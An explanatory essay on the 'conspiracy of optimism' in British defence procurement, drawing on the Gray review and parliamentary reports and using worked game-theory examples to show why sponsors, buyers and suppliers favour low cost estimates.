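# Buyer complicity in optimistic bids: the "conspiracy of optimism" in procurement and in the approval of AI plans

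## What is the "conspiracy of optimism"?

The "conspiracy of optimism" is one explanation of why large public projects, especially weapons programmes, tend to cost more than the figure governments approved. In this explanation, firms quote low to win the work, and people inside the buying organisation welcome the low quote because a cheap project is easier to get past whoever controls the money. British MPs and ministers have used the phrase about the Ministry of Defence, and American officials have used a similar one, the "conspiracy of hope". The idea could apply wherever one party draws up a plan and another has to approve it, including when people approve plans that AI systems propose.

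Suppose a navy wants a new supply ship and has £320 million in its budget for one. A shipyard quotes £300 million. The defence ministry official handling the purchase has a file on three earlier ships of about the same size, which cost between £410 million and £480 million in today's prices. But he also knows that any figure above £320 million will get the project cancelled, so he passes on the yard's quote without questioning it. A committee of senior officials approves the ship, which arrives years late and costs £450 million.

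The navy is the sponsor, the body on the buyer's side that wants the project and argues for it. The committee is the approver, which decides whether the project may go ahead, and the shipyard is the supplier. The official between them works for the buyer and is central to the story because he has both the quote and the old bills.

In *A UK Perspective On Defence Equipment Acquisition*, Kirkpatrick (2003) described the British system of the time. A "Capability Manager" on the Ministry of Defence's central staff started a project when analysis predicted a gap in what the armed forces could do, and a joint team of ministry and contractors' staff then managed it. The contractors' staff left the team while firms competed for the work, and the winner's staff rejoined afterwards. Kirkpatrick, who had once worked on cost forecasting for the ministry, warned that conflicts of interest between customer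 and supplier were still inevitable.

### Two gates and two estimates

British defence projects of that period needed approval twice. Approval at Initial Gate let a project into its Assessment Phase, in which the team compared options and studied the risks. Main Gate was the main investment decision, made after a more rigorous examination, and demonstration and manufacture followed. The two gates were introduced by "Smart Acquisition", a 1998 reform package. An older procedure, dating back to a 1969 report, had required at least four approvals before manufacture, and the reformers dropped two to save time. A project in serious trouble still had to return for another approval. The Ministry of Defence has since changed the system again, and its 2022 paper *The Drivers of Defence Cost Inflation* refers to three stages.

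In the Assessment Phase, a buyer pays to find out what a project will really cost, so a buyer who skimps on it can keep a low estimate for longer. According to the National Audit Office's *Major Projects Report 2003* (2004), the yearly review of big defence projects by Parliament's spending auditor, average spending in that phase was well below the level that Smart Acquisition suggested. For one project, a fleet of cargo and recovery vehicles, the Ministry of Defence skipped the formal phase, partly to get the vehicles sooner. The project then fell behind schedule because neither the ministry nor industry understood the requirement well enough.

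Each project also had two cost estimates. The 50 per cent estimate is the cost that a project has an even chance of not exceeding, and the 90 per cent estimate is the cost that it has a nine-in-ten chance of not exceeding. The ministry built its budget from the 50 per cent figures but approved spending up to the 90 per cent figure. Officials called the gap between the two the "risk differential". The National Audit Office described the 50 per cent figure slightly differently, as the cost if half of a project's risks come about, and the 90 per cent figure as the cost if all the identified risks do. By that description, neither figure includes risks that nobody identified.

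Suppose the official in the invented purchase submits £300 million as his 50 per cent estimate and £340 million as his 90 per cent estimate. The final cost of £450 million is then far more than the committee thought it was agreeing to. One such case proves little, since about one project in ten should overshoot even a sound 90 per cent figure. A run of cases is better evidence, because if a ministry's 50 per cent estimates were sound, about half of its projects would come in under them. The National Audit Office found instead that the costs and delivery dates of more than two thirds of projects had moved away from the 50 per cent figures towards the 90 per cent ones, and in a very few cases past them. It concluded that optimism still prevailed in the first appraisal of projects. The sample was small (only 20 projects in the review had passed Main Gate), but this is decent evidence that the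 estimates tended to be too low, though it doesn't show why.

### Cost growth and dearer weapons

Cost growth is the difference between a project's estimated cost at a stated approval point and its later or final cost. The result depends on which approval point and which estimate are used, so both need stating. The invented ship's cost grew by £150 million (50 per cent) against its 50 per cent estimate of £300 million, but by only £110 million (32 per cent) against its 90 per cent estimate of £340 million.

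Weapons also become more expensive from one generation to the next, which the Ministry of Defence treats separately as cost escalation. Kirkpatrick estimated that the unit production cost of most classes of equipment rose by 5 to 10 per cent a year above inflation. For British combat aircraft during the Cold War, the rate was about 10 per cent, or a tenfold increase between generations 25 years apart. Even at 5 per cent, the cost more than triples over the same period. Kirkpatrick thought this was a rational response to new technology and to what rival countries were building. A fighter could cost ten times as much as its predecessor and still show no cost growth, provided that the estimators had forecast the increase.

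Escalation and cost growth are related. An estimator who bases the price of a new ship on an old one and forgets about escalation will underestimate the cost, and the ministry lists this as one cause of cost growth. In many countries escalation also outpaces growth in the defence budget, so sponsors have to fit more expensive equipment into a budget that hasn't kept up, and a low estimate is one way to do that.

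Cost growth can begin after approval, too. A ministry that is short of cash this year may slow production to spread the payments, and pay more in total. So a rising bill does not by itself prove that the original estimate was wrong, let alone deliberately wrong.

### Bias, misrepresentation and complicity

Where the estimate really was too low, people tend to run together several accounts of how it got that way.

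Optimism bias is an honest error in which people expect lower costs, shorter schedules and fewer problems than occur, and believe the figures they submit. To show that it was at work, a researcher would want evidence that the estimators' private expectations matched those figures. Finding the same optimism in people who had nothing to gain from a low estimate would also help.

Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately understating a cost, schedule or risk to win approval. The best evidence is an internal estimate higher than the one the firm or project team submitted, or a manager's written instruction to the estimators to lower the number. Failing that, there may be a later admission.

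A buyer is complicit in a low estimate when its staff accept it, encourage it or leave it untested despite having reason to think it too low, even if they state no false figure themselves. This is separate from dishonesty by the seller, since a shipyard can believe its own quote when the official who accepts it does not, and can also deceive a ministry that did its best to check. Proving complicity requires showing that the buyer had contrary information before approval and went ahead without resolving the conflict. That information could be the bills for similar ships or an independent estimate, meaning one from people who neither want the project nor stand to earn money from building it. Complicity is hardest to prove when the buyer left the estimate untested, because an office without enough skilled staff does the same, and the Ministry of Defence acknowledges that it struggles to compete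 with private firms for such staff.

In July 2008 the *Thirty-Third Report* of the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, examined the purchase of four landing ships. The initial contract was for £332 million, and the final cost was about 80 per cent higher. An analysis of what similar ships had cost, in Britain and abroad, showed that £589 million was within the expected range. The committee called the original budget wholly unrealistic, and on those numbers it is hard to disagree. But whether the ministry was complicit depends on whether anyone there had made that comparison, or had chosen not to make it, before the contract.

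In its 2022 paper, the ministry says there is "no evidence of strategic misrepresentation within the department". It based this on a review of published literature and some internal reports, and did not check individual estimates to see who had known what, so the statement is weak evidence either way. Under optimism bias, the same review also lists an argument by academics that the army, navy and air force *rationally* favour bids with low costs and high benefits, because a project is less likely to face cuts once it is in the programme. Services that favour such bids because they benefit from them are not simply making an honest mistake. The ministry partly concedes this when it adds that some of these causes may also relate to strategic misrepresentation. Much of what it describes would be buyer complicity, which has no separate heading in the paper.

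### Why "conspiracy"?

"Conspiracy" here means aligned interests, which require no secret meeting. The clearest description comes from a former US intelligence official, once in charge of acquisition for the Director of National Intelligence, in the Potomac Institute's *Why Can't We Get Acquisitions Right?*. "Without ever having a conspiratorial conversation", people across government and industry each hope that the money will turn up even if it is not in the budget, that the requirements are achievable, that the technical risks are manageable, or that they will win the competition.

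Hope of this kind is only optimism bias. On this account, it becomes a conspiracy when people see that something is wrong and keep quiet, which makes them complicit. They are sometimes reluctant to challenge one another because the programme might suffer, and everybody's hopes with it.

The Public Accounts Committee made the point more bluntly about Britain. It saw a conspiracy of optimism in project teams and in industry, and thought it extended to the ministry's leaders, who often seemed willing to accept whichever estimate was "the nearest match to the available resources". In the invented purchase, that would mean accepting the £300 million quote because it is closest to the £320 million budget. The committee cited two exchanges from its oral hearings and said only that leaders "often appear willing" to do this, so the claim is the judgement of well-informed MPs rather than a measurement.

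### Where the phrase comes from

It is not clear who first used the phrase, but it is older than the British defence reports that used it. A University of Arizona thesis, *A conspiracy of optimism* (1991), applied it to the management of the US national forests after 1945, and so did Hirt (1994) in a book of the same title. According to the summary of the book in High Country News' *Conspiracy of Optimism*, Forest Service managers trusted their talents and technology, took up clearcutting, and found that it failed as a sustainable practice. There is no obvious link between the forestry and defence uses of the phrase, and the two sets of writers may well have come up with it independently.

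The phrase had entered the academic literature on British defence by 2008. In *Changing behaviours in defence acquisition*, a game-theory paper from the defence ministry's science laboratory, Gardener and Moffat (2008) named the conspiracy of optimism as an important factor in the start of many projects. They cited paragraph 25 of a House of Commons Defence Committee report on procurement from the 2003–04 session. They may have been citing the report for the idea rather than the wording, so the citation is not enough to credit the committee with the phrase.

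Public Finance's *Minister brushes off MPs criticisms of defence buying* (2004) described that committee's report as a scathing attack on Smart Acquisition and quoted the defence minister, Lord Bach, as saying he "cannot accept" its conclusions. In October the government called the report "a flawed document" and rejected many of its findings (Hansard, 2004). But within four years, Gardener and Moffat were running workshops and experiments on the conspiracy of optimism, as part of an effort by the ministry and its contractors to change how their people behaved.

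The Public Accounts Committee took up the phrase in 2008, when it asked the ministry and industry to move from a conspiracy of optimism to "greater realism". *Review of Acquisition* (Gray, 2009) then gave the ministry a much fuller official diagnosis. In a report for the Centre for Policy Studies, a think tank, Antonia Cox used the phrase to explain why the ministry ordered too much equipment and costed it too low. Her explanation was that the ministry rarely cancels equipment once it has bought it. The news site politics.co.uk covered her report in *Defence's 'conspiracy of optimism' targeted*.

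By February 2011 the Defence Secretary, Liam Fox, was using the phrase. The Independent's *Liam Fox in Ministry of Defence costs crackdown* previewed a speech he was about to give to the think tank Civitas. The ministry's 15 largest projects were then £8.8 billion over budget. Fox planned to criticise a conspiracy of optimism, at the ministry and in industry, that was "based on poor cost-estimation" and "unrealistic time-scales". This is closer to a charge of incompetence than of shared interest. Better estimators would fix poor estimation, but they would not help much if their superiors preferred the low number.

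The American "conspiracy of hope" has a better-documented origin. In 2005 the Pentagon ordered an assessment of how it bought equipment, led by Ronald Kadish, a retired air force general. The panel published its findings in *Defense Acquisition Performance Assessment Report* (Kadish, Abbott and colleagues, 2006). In the Potomac Institute article, the former official claims to have suggested the phrase during that study and adds that Kadish adopted it. Kadish certainly used it in March 2006, when he testified to Congress that the Pentagon should budget to "high confidence estimates" to avoid the conspiracy of hope (*The Defense Acquisition Performance Review Project*, Kadish, 2006). In British terms, that would mean budgeting nearer to the 90 per cent figure than the 50 per cent one.

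Americans now use the "optimism" wording as well. An article in the July–August 2025 issue of Defense Acquisition Magazine applies it to an "often-unintentional" bias that comes from pressure on programme managers and contractors. That is a much milder charge than the one MPs made in 2008, that ministry leaders settled for the estimate that fitted the available money. Only the MPs' charge, if true, amounts to complicity, because the people the magazine describes mostly do not notice what they are doing.

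## What have reviews of British defence buying found?

In December 2008 the Defence Secretary, John Hutton, appointed Bernard Gray to lead an independent review of how the Ministry of Defence buys equipment and to suggest ways of delivering projects within budget and on time. Reviewers had complained about poor cost and time estimates since the 1960s, and several rounds of reform had not fixed them. Gray's *Review of Acquisition for the Secretary of State for Defence* (2009) found that projects on average cost 40 per cent more than first estimated and took 80 per cent longer. He blamed this partly on weak estimating skills, but mostly on incentives that made low estimates useful to the people who submitted them.

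His team worked for six months and held more than 200 discussions with officials, officers, suppliers and foreign governments. Consultants from L.E.K. went through the ministry's project records with its staff. About 150 programmes had significant data, and the team concentrated on just over 40 with the fullest records. It called these a "floating sample", because the projects in each calculation varied with the figures available. Some calculations covered about 90 projects and others as few as 15.

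The team made some choices that raise the measured growth, and they seem right. It measured cost per unit, so that buying less could not hide an overrun. If a ministry budgets £1 billion for ten aircraft and gets only eight for the money, its total spending is unchanged but each aircraft costs 25 per cent more. The headline figures also exclude projects less than three quarters of the way through the time between Main Gate and entry into service, because overruns tend to emerge late and younger projects would understate them. As far as the records allowed, the team also adjusted for changes in what the services had asked for, so the growth is not simply due to added features.

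### Most of the growth came before Main Gate

The team set the 50 per cent estimate at Initial Gate to 100 and followed the average from there.

| | Initial Gate | Main Gate | Latest forecast or final figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per unit | 100 | 127 | 142 |
| Time to entry into service | 100 | 154 | 181 |

On these averages, a ship estimated at £100 million at Initial Gate would be estimated at £127 million by Main Gate, the main investment decision, and would finally cost £142 million. Of the 42 percentage points of cost growth, 27 came before Main Gate, as did 54 of the 81 points of growth in time. The National Audit Office's yearly reviews started counting at Main Gate, so they missed about two thirds of the growth.

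Some change in the estimates between the gates is healthy, since the Assessment Phase is meant to show what the equipment will cost. But if the first estimates were sound, some would rise during that phase and others would fall, and the average would move by much less than 27 per cent. It might still rise a little, because a 50 per cent estimate is a midpoint and a project can overrun by far more than it can save. A few large overruns will therefore pull the average up even when half the projects come in under their estimates.

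The 90 per cent dates are a better check, because a project should miss such a date only one time in ten. Among mature projects in the main programme, only 52 per cent had met, or looked likely to meet, the 90 per cent date approved at Main Gate. A few very late projects cannot explain this, because each counts as one miss, however late it is.

The 142 figure is less certain than it looks because it combines growth from two groups of projects. The growth before Main Gate comes from about 45 projects that had estimates at both gates, and the growth afterwards comes from 49 mature projects, many of them different ones. Only 15 mature projects had cost figures for the whole journey, and their costs grew by 33 per cent. Only 23 had time figures for the whole journey, and their schedules grew by 49 per cent, well below the combined figure of 81 per cent. Gray's team preferred the combined figures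 because, they argued, the smaller group contained too many projects that were running to schedule. That argument is reasonable, and the growth is large on either figure, but the 40 per cent is an estimate and not a direct measurement.

After Main Gate, projects worth more than £400 million rose from 127 to 155 on the index, while smaller ones hardly changed on average. The comparison covered 27 large projects and 22 smaller ones, so it is only a rough guide. The team assumed the same growth before Main Gate for projects of every size, so it could not tell whether small projects started out with better estimates.

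Gray accepted that the Smart Acquisition reforms had probably done some good, but warned that the data could not show how much. Projects run under the reforms showed almost no average cost growth after Main Gate, against 22 per cent for the rest. But they were also much shorter and had an average value of £155 million, compared with £1,157 million for the others. The comparison therefore could not confirm the belief, held by some, that the problem lay with a few old projects and that Smart Acquisition projects had escaped it.

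The ministry could have learned more about projects before committing to them. The reformers of 1998 had suggested spending about 15 per cent of a project's money before Main Gate, but the team found that the share was about 5 per cent across 44 projects that finished that stage between 1975 and 2007. Many business cases also reached the approving board without a full range of estimates, the usual way to show an approver how uncertain a figure is.

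### Incentives inside the ministry

Gray agreed that estimates were poor partly because new technology is hard to price and the ministry had let its skills run down. But he also wrote that many people in the system had "a vested interest in optimistically mis-estimating the outcome".

Gray's explanation begins with the rivalry between the services. The army, navy and air force each have more good projects than the budget will cover. If the navy shortens its list, the money it gives up goes to the other two. Each service also expects the planners to cut everybody's bids, so it asks for more than it hopes to get. Gray compared this to a problem in game theory, in which overbidding is each service's best move whatever the others do, but together they produce a programme the ministry can't afford. He thought more money would not help for long, because each service would have further good projects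 waiting.

A service that wants many projects from a limited budget also has a reason to price them low. If it gives the true cost of a ship, the approver may decide the country can do without it, but a low figure allows work to start. The service can deal with the rising cost later, and at worst it will face criticism and a delay.

The low figure is only safe if the ministry will not cancel the ship when the real cost appears, and the ministry rarely cancelled anything. It had cancelled one of the 40 projects that had passed Initial Gate since April 2004, and fewer than 5 per cent of the roughly 165 projects active in that period. Gray argued that by the time a project has passed Initial Gate, local politicians, the government's business department and industry are likely to have come out in support of it, and the decision is no longer the ministry's alone. He also noted that most projects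 fill a need already laid down in defence policy, which is a more innocent reason for cancelling so few. The low cancellation rate meant that a sponsor had little to fear from a low estimate, though it doesn't show that the ministry was keeping bad projects alive.

The ministry had tried to control rivalry between the services by having a central team, the Capability Sponsor, choose equipment. Its officers came from all three services and returned to them after a few years, and their seniors there decided on their promotion. In April 2009, people from a single-service background held 68 per cent of the team's senior posts. Interviewees confirmed that the services told their officers what they wanted and expected them to pursue it. An officer who marked down his own service's aircraft for the good of defence as a whole would be doing the team's job, but he might harm his chances of promotion.

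The head of the team was in a similar position. He put the equipment plan to the Defence Board, which included the chiefs of the three services, and all its military members outranked him. Gray counted the stars that marked each officer's rank and found that the head of the team could lose an argument by 25 stars to 3. The chiefs had little reason to restrain one another either. Each had something close to a veto over any project, but using it invited the others to use theirs, and all three were better off if nobody did. A separate board approved individual projects, but the Defence Board had the final say.

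The people who estimated costs faced the same pressures. Estimates usually came from Defence Equipment and Support, the ministry's buying organisation, with help from industry. Team leaders there described pressure from the Capability Sponsor to produce an "acceptable" figure, and a leader who held out risked being seen as obstructive or "not a team player". The pressure was worse for a serving officer whose counterpart in the central team came from the same service, because he could seem to be depriving his own service of equipment. Gray called this evidence anecdotal, but it is some of the most important in his review because it describes a buyer asking for low estimates, not merely accepting them.

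Few of these people would still be in post when the costs fell due. Military officers changed jobs about every two years. The average project under way in 2009 was first forecast to take 67 months from Initial Gate to service. With the average overrun, it would take about ten years, or five postings.

Officials used the term "entry-ism" for getting a project into the programme on false terms. The simplest way was to give an unrealistically low cost. Another was to win approval for a basic version of the equipment and add the expensive features afterwards. The first estimate might then be accurate for the basic version, even though the sponsor had always intended to add to it.

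Gray did not accuse anyone of bad faith. He wrote that the incentives led principled people to act in ways that harmed the ministry as a whole, and that officers felt a moral duty to get the best equipment for troops whose lives would depend on it. But an officer is still complicit if they know an estimate is too low and let it through because they sincerely believe the navy needs the ship.

Most of this account rests on interviews and on reasoning about motives. The cost figures show that the estimates were too low, but sincere optimism by everyone involved would have produced much the same figures. Evidence on whether estimates improved when the incentives changed would help test this account.

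The ministry's purchases for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan offer such a comparison. Commanders there could ask for "urgent operational requirements", which the ministry bought through a faster process and paid for largely outside the normal equipment budget. In a sample of 321 of these purchases, 88 per cent met or looked likely to meet their 90 per cent dates, against 52 per cent in the main programme. Sound estimates should produce a figure of about 90 per cent, so the urgent purchases came very close. But they were also smaller and needed less new technology, and the team measured them against the latest approved date, not the original one. The comparison is therefore consistent with Gray's account but is only weak evidence for it.

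Better evidence comes from what Gray heard about budgets for maintaining equipment already in service. The people drawing up these budgets also expected a cut, but they faced no risk that somebody would cancel the equipment for being too expensive. They tended to ask for too much, pricing an ideal level of maintenance so that enough would remain after the cut. Honest optimism would make both kinds of estimate too low. If the same ministry gave low figures for new equipment and high figures for maintenance, its staff were probably responding to what each figure would get them. This evidence is only suggestive, because Gray heard about the high bids in discussions and could not say how large they were.

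### Estimates the ministry had and did not use

A buyer is complicit only if it had reason to think that an estimate was too low. Gray found that people at the centre of the ministry and in its buying organisation widely recognised the earliest estimates, including those at Initial Gate, as unrealistically optimistic. That belief alone comes close to showing complicity, but it concerns estimates in general. A committee may know that most estimates are too low without knowing whether a particular one is, or by how much.

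The ministry also had more specific warnings. It sometimes had an independent estimate but left out its conclusions when planning the cost of the equipment programme. It also left out some costs it was already contracted to pay, hoping to avoid them, and occasionally the cost of continuing core activities, because the figures were inconvenient. Optimism bias about technology does not explain why it left out contracted costs.

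The buying organisation had its own team of cost specialists, which Gray called semi-independent because it belonged to the same organisation as the project teams. Until 2008, project teams generally used it only when they chose to. That year the ministry began requiring checks of cost models and estimates at both gates for projects worth more than £100 million, but the change was still new when Gray wrote. Several people told him it had been hard to get independent checks considered, particularly when they contradicted the project team's figure or put an approval at risk. Others described much of the official scrutiny as "box ticking".

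For a number of projects, high-level comparisons with the cost of other work had shown that the project team's estimate was far too low, and the eventual costs bore out the comparisons. This is the strongest evidence of buyer complicity in the review, because somebody on the buyer's side already had a more accurate figure than the one in the business case.

Gray's wording leaves unclear how often this happened, since "sometimes", "on occasion" and "a number of" could describe a handful of projects or a common habit. It is also unclear whether the approving board saw the higher figures. The board was complicit if it saw them and approved the project anyway, but if the project team withheld them, the team was complicit and the board was deceived. Finding out which happened requires the papers for the particular project. Gray recommended making independent estimates compulsory in every business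 case, along with a wider set of reforms.

### What suppliers gained

Suppliers have a part in this account, though a smaller one than the ministry's. When officials first explore an idea for new equipment, they ask companies what it might cost. A company may fear that if its estimate is too high, a rival will offer a lower one and have the advantage when the competition begins. Gray thought that enthusiasts in industry played down costs and difficulties, "either deliberately or through mistake". In his view, suppliers benefited from supporting unrealistic figures until late in a project, when they had to commit to firm ones.

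A supplier's low figure is useful to the sponsor too. If the ministry's own project team has produced a cautious estimate, officers in the central team can point to the supplier's lower one and ask why the ministry is being so pessimistic. Gray described the suppliers as giving comfort to officers who wanted to override their own side's caution. This can happen without any agreement between the sponsor and the supplier.

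A fixed-price contract ought to discourage optimistic bids, because a supplier that bids too low has to bear the loss. Gray found that the ministry undermined these contracts by changing its requirements after signing and by asking suppliers to slow down when it ran short of cash. Each request let the supplier reopen the price, and perhaps recover the cost of its own mistakes as well. A supplier that could count on such requests had less to fear from a low bid. Projects with firm prices showed less cost growth than those with other kinds of contract. But Gray warned that suppliers on firm and fixed prices had probably included more money for risk at the start, in which case the ministry may have paid for the lower cost growth through a higher initial price.

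Company leaders told the team that they wanted the system to change. One senior figure said that industry made more money under the existing system but would prefer a sounder programme. Others complained that delayed projects tied up money that could go into new technology, and that rising costs made British equipment harder to export. The team was surprised, since a sounder programme would mean fewer projects. The companies may well have been sincere, but it is easy to tell a reviewer that one favours reform, and a firm that wants every bidder to give honest estimates can still lose a competition if it is the only one that does.

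Gray offers less evidence about suppliers than about the ministry. He explains why a company might bid low and reports that some did play down costs, but he doesn't claim to know which of them believed their own figures. He also says it was often unclear whether a project overran because of the first estimate, the ministry's management or the supplier's work.

### Low estimates and delay

A low estimate can also damage projects whose own estimates were sound. When projects look cheaper than they are, the ministry takes on more of them than it can afford. Its plans for future equipment came to £142 billion in 2005 and £235 billion in 2009, and its buying organisation started each financial year with about 10 per cent more work planned than it could pay for. The ministry slowed projects down to stay within budget, but this raised the total cost because teams stayed on the payroll for longer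 and old equipment had to be kept running.

These delays may therefore account for some of the cost index's growth from 100 to 142. A ship the navy had priced correctly could still overrun because an aircraft that someone else had priced too low was using up the money. An approver who saw the ship's estimate would have no reason to doubt it.

Gray's summary puts the yearly cost of delay at between £900 million and £2.2 billion. A later chapter gives the lower figure as £1 billion, but the difference appears to be rounding, as the detailed estimates add up to between £920 million and £2.15 billion. More than half of the total is extra spending within projects. The rest includes the cost of keeping older equipment in service, suppliers' overheads, and the ministry's staff time. The team had few examples and called the result highly indicative. Even the lower figure is large compared with a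 yearly budget of about £6 billion for new equipment.

In the ministry's own records over five years, by contrast, project teams attributed 86 per cent of the delay after Main Gate to "technical factors" and very little to budgets or changed requirements. Yet they attributed only 11 per cent of the cost increases to technical factors, and the people the reviewers interviewed regarded changed requirements as a major cause of trouble. The teams were reporting on their own projects, and may have found it easier to admit to a technical problem than to a change of mind. Gray may also have given too much weight to budgets and too little to the difficulty of the engineering. He acknowledged that when a project hits a technical problem in a year when the ministry is also short of money, nobody can say exactly which of the two caused the delay.

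### Later inquiries

The National Audit Office's 2003 review found that early estimates were generally optimistic, but it criticised only the estimating. In 2008 the Public Accounts Committee went further and accused the ministry's leaders of accepting whichever estimate fitted the budget. Gray's review gave that charge much stronger support by describing the pressures on the officials concerned and citing estimates they had ignored.

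The National Audit Office later asked RAND Europe why the problems persisted after so many attempts to learn from them. RAND Europe answered in 2021, and its *Assessing the challenges in UK defence equipment acquisition* gives the main findings. The researchers drew on decades of the institute's earlier work and found that a "culture of optimism" ran through decisions on defence equipment and distorted the assumptions behind them. They also found that the system was prone to moral hazard, meaning that people took too many risks because they faced few consequences for poor delivery. A lack of institutional memory added to these problems, since lessons from one project often failed to reach the next.

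This is mostly a finding of poor estimating, since everyone in a culture of optimism could believe what they write. RAND Europe comes closer to describing complicity when it says that the importance of setting money aside for risk is "appreciated in theory but not implemented in practice". An office that knows it needs a reserve and submits a budget without one has reason to think the budget is too low. But RAND Europe does not say that anyone left the reserve out to win approval, and its recommendations concentrate on tougher scrutiny, better skills and clearer lessons.

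The Ministry of Defence produced its own evidence summary in 2022 because the Public Accounts Committee had asked for a study of "attitudes and behaviours" in defence buying as well as statistics. The ministry listed optimism bias as one of three causes of cost growth, along with workforce problems and a poor understanding of risk. It named Gray's review among the inquiries that had identified this bias. This is a mild reading of Gray, who had written that the armed forces had a "systematic incentive" to underestimate costs, which suggests they may have done so knowingly.

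The summary is not independent support for Gray either, because it takes some of its evidence from Gray's review. It cites the review on the pressure on the buying organisation to accept unrealistic costs. It draws on academic work for its points that staff move on before the costs come due and that contractors bid low because projects are hard to cancel, but Gray had already made the first of these points.

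The ministry added that data from 2021 suggested more than 70 per cent of its major programmes would stay within the cost expected when their full business case was approved, the main investment decision in the newer system. It took this as a sign that cost growth was more likely early in a project, which agrees with Gray's finding that most of the growth came before Main Gate. However, the figure is a forecast, and Gray had found that overruns tend to show up late. It also does not measure how much the estimates had already risen before the full business case.

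In the same paper, the Ministry of Defence gave a reason why officials might understate costs on purpose. When a project overruns, the ministry may pay for it with money from projects it has not yet committed to, including well-run ones. The ministry wrote that taking money from careful teams but not from unrealistic ones may encourage the "strategic underestimation of costs". It had said two pages earlier that there was no evidence of strategic misrepresentation in the department.

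## Why would a buyer prefer a low estimate to a true one?

The ministry's worry that careful teams lose money to unrealistic ones is about incentives. Simple arithmetic with invented numbers can show how strong those incentives might be.

Suppose a navy wants a ship that is worth 100 points to it. If it submits the true cost, it has a 30 per cent chance of approval. If it submits a low figure, it has a 90 per cent chance, but the true cost will come out eventually, and there is a chance *q* that the approver will then cancel the ship. Cancellation leaves the navy with a loss of 20 points, because it has no ship and has wasted time and credibility.

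Honesty is worth 30 points on average (30 per cent of 100). The low figure is worth:

0.9 × [100 × (1 − q) − 20 × q] = 0.9 × (100 − 120q)

If the approver cancels 5 per cent of the ships that overrun, the low figure is worth 84.6 points, nearly three times as much as the true one. The low figure remains the navy's better choice until *q*, the share of overrunning ships that the approver cancels, reaches about 56 per cent. Gray found that the ministry cancelled fewer than 5 per cent of its projects. His figure includes projects that kept to their budgets, so the rate for bad overruns may have been higher, but it would have to be about eleven times that figure to change the navy's choice.

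The 30 per cent is the least certain number here. If the ship has a 60 per cent chance of approval at its true cost, a cancellation rate of 28 per cent is enough to make an honest estimate the better choice. The temptation to quote low is therefore greatest for projects that would struggle to win approval at their true cost, which are also the projects where the approver most needs an accurate estimate.

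Harsher penalties have little effect while cancellation is rare. With *q* at 5 per cent, the loss from a cancelled ship would have to exceed 1,200 points, twelve times the ship's value, for the navy to prefer the true figure.

The officer who submits the estimate has even less to fear than the navy does, since he will probably have changed jobs by the time the real cost emerges. Smith (2022), in *Defence Acquisition and Procurement*, quotes National Audit Office figures in which the median project ran for 77 months and the official responsible for it stayed for a median of 22 months. The government cancelled the RAF's Nimrod MRA4 patrol aircraft in 2010, fourteen years after it was ordered, and a cancellation that far off is a weak deterrent even if it is certain.

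### Two services and one budget

Other services' estimates matter too. Gray compared the services' rivalry to the problem in game theory usually called the prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose the ministry has £500 million to spend. The navy wants two ships and the army wants two fleets of vehicles, and each of the four projects would cost £250 million. Each service can submit the true costs of its projects or half those amounts. The ministry starts with the lowest estimates and approves as many projects as appear to fit the budget.

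If both services give honest estimates, the ministry can afford one ship and one fleet, which arrive on time and are worth 60 points each. If only the navy halves its cost estimates, the ministry approves both ships and one fleet. The three projects really cost £750 million, so the ministry delays them all and each is worth only 35 points. If both services halve their estimates, the ministry approves all four projects. These really cost £1 billion, so the delays are longer and each project is worth 20 points.

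| | Army gives true costs | Army gives low costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Navy gives true costs** | Navy 60, army 60 | Navy 35, army 70 |
| **Navy gives low costs** | Navy 70, army 35 | Navy 40, army 40 |

If the army is honest, the navy gets 70 points by quoting low and 60 by telling the truth. If the army quotes low, the navy gets 40 by doing the same and 35 by telling the truth. So the navy quotes low either way, and so does the army. They end up with 40 points each when they could have had 60.

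The result depends on how badly delay damages the projects. If long delays cut the value of each of the four projects below 17.5 points, a service with a dishonest rival would do better to tell the truth. Each service would still prefer to be the only one that quoted low.

Whether the navy gains from a low figure also depends on who pays for the overruns. It gains here because the army's vehicles share the delay that the second ship causes. If each service had its own £250 million and covered its own overruns, the navy could start two ships but afford to finish only one. It would do no better than the 60 points it gets for honesty, and probably worse because of the money wasted on the unfinished ship.

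Services also compete again in later budgets, which gives them a reason to cooperate. Suppose each quotes true costs until the other cheats, then quotes low in every later round. The navy gains 10 points once by cheating and loses 20 in every later round. Honesty is better for the navy as long as it gives each round at least a third as much weight as the one before. That condition is easy to meet, but the army also has to find out that the navy cheated. If the overrun takes six years to appear, both officers will have moved on, and their successors may blame it on the engineering.

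Gardener and Moffat used game theory and workshops to develop a theory of the conspiracy of optimism, then tested it experimentally. Their references include Robert Axelrod's book on the evolution of cooperation and other work on the prisoner's dilemma, so they were probably interested in how rivals learn to trust each other. Their abstract doesn't include the results, so it doesn't show whether real officials and contractors behaved as the theory predicts.

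The economist Keith Hartley has also applied game theory to the problem. *UK defence inflation and cost escalation* (Hartley, 2016) combines it with public choice analysis, which assumes that officials and politicians pursue their own interests much as firms and shoppers do. It is the source of the ministry's statement that the services rationally favour low bids. In *Augustine, costs and defense industries*, Hartley (2022) used public choice to explain why each generation of weapons costs more than the last. He argued that procurement officials and the armed forces try to maximise their budgets, scientists and engineers enjoy advancing technology, and firms want profits. He found this explanation attractive but warned that it "needs much more theoretical modelling and empirical testing". The same caution applies to the payoff table above, which shows that sensible people could produce a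 programme nobody wanted, but not that British officers were playing this game.

### Why a supplier bids low

The navy also needs a supplier willing to quote the low figure. In the invented example above, the navy had £320 million for a supply ship that eventually cost £450 million. Suppose two shipyards both know the true cost. A yard that bids £450 million will lose if its rival bids £300 million. If both bid £450 million, the navy can't afford the ship. So a yard has a reason to bid below £320 million even without a rival.

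A realistic bid would therefore hurt the navy as well as the yard. Smith writes that a firm has an incentive to bid low so that the buyer commits itself, and that the conspiracy of optimism may make the buyer "happy to collude". He means the part of the buyer that sponsors the project. The taxpayer, who is also the buyer in a sense, would have preferred to know about the £450 million.

Whether the yard loses money depends on the contract. Under a firm price of £300 million, it must in principle absorb the other £150 million. Under a cost-plus contract, the ministry pays the whole overrun. Under a target-cost contract, buyer and supplier split any overrun in an agreed ratio. Hartley's example in the Institute of Economic Affairs' *The case for markets in defence* (2023) is an 80:20 split. With a target of £300 million, the ministry would then pay £120 million of the overrun and the yard £30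 million. If the yard expects a £50 million profit from exporting the same design, a low bid is worthwhile under the 80:20 contract. Under the firm price, it would also have to recover at least £100 million from the ministry to avoid a loss.

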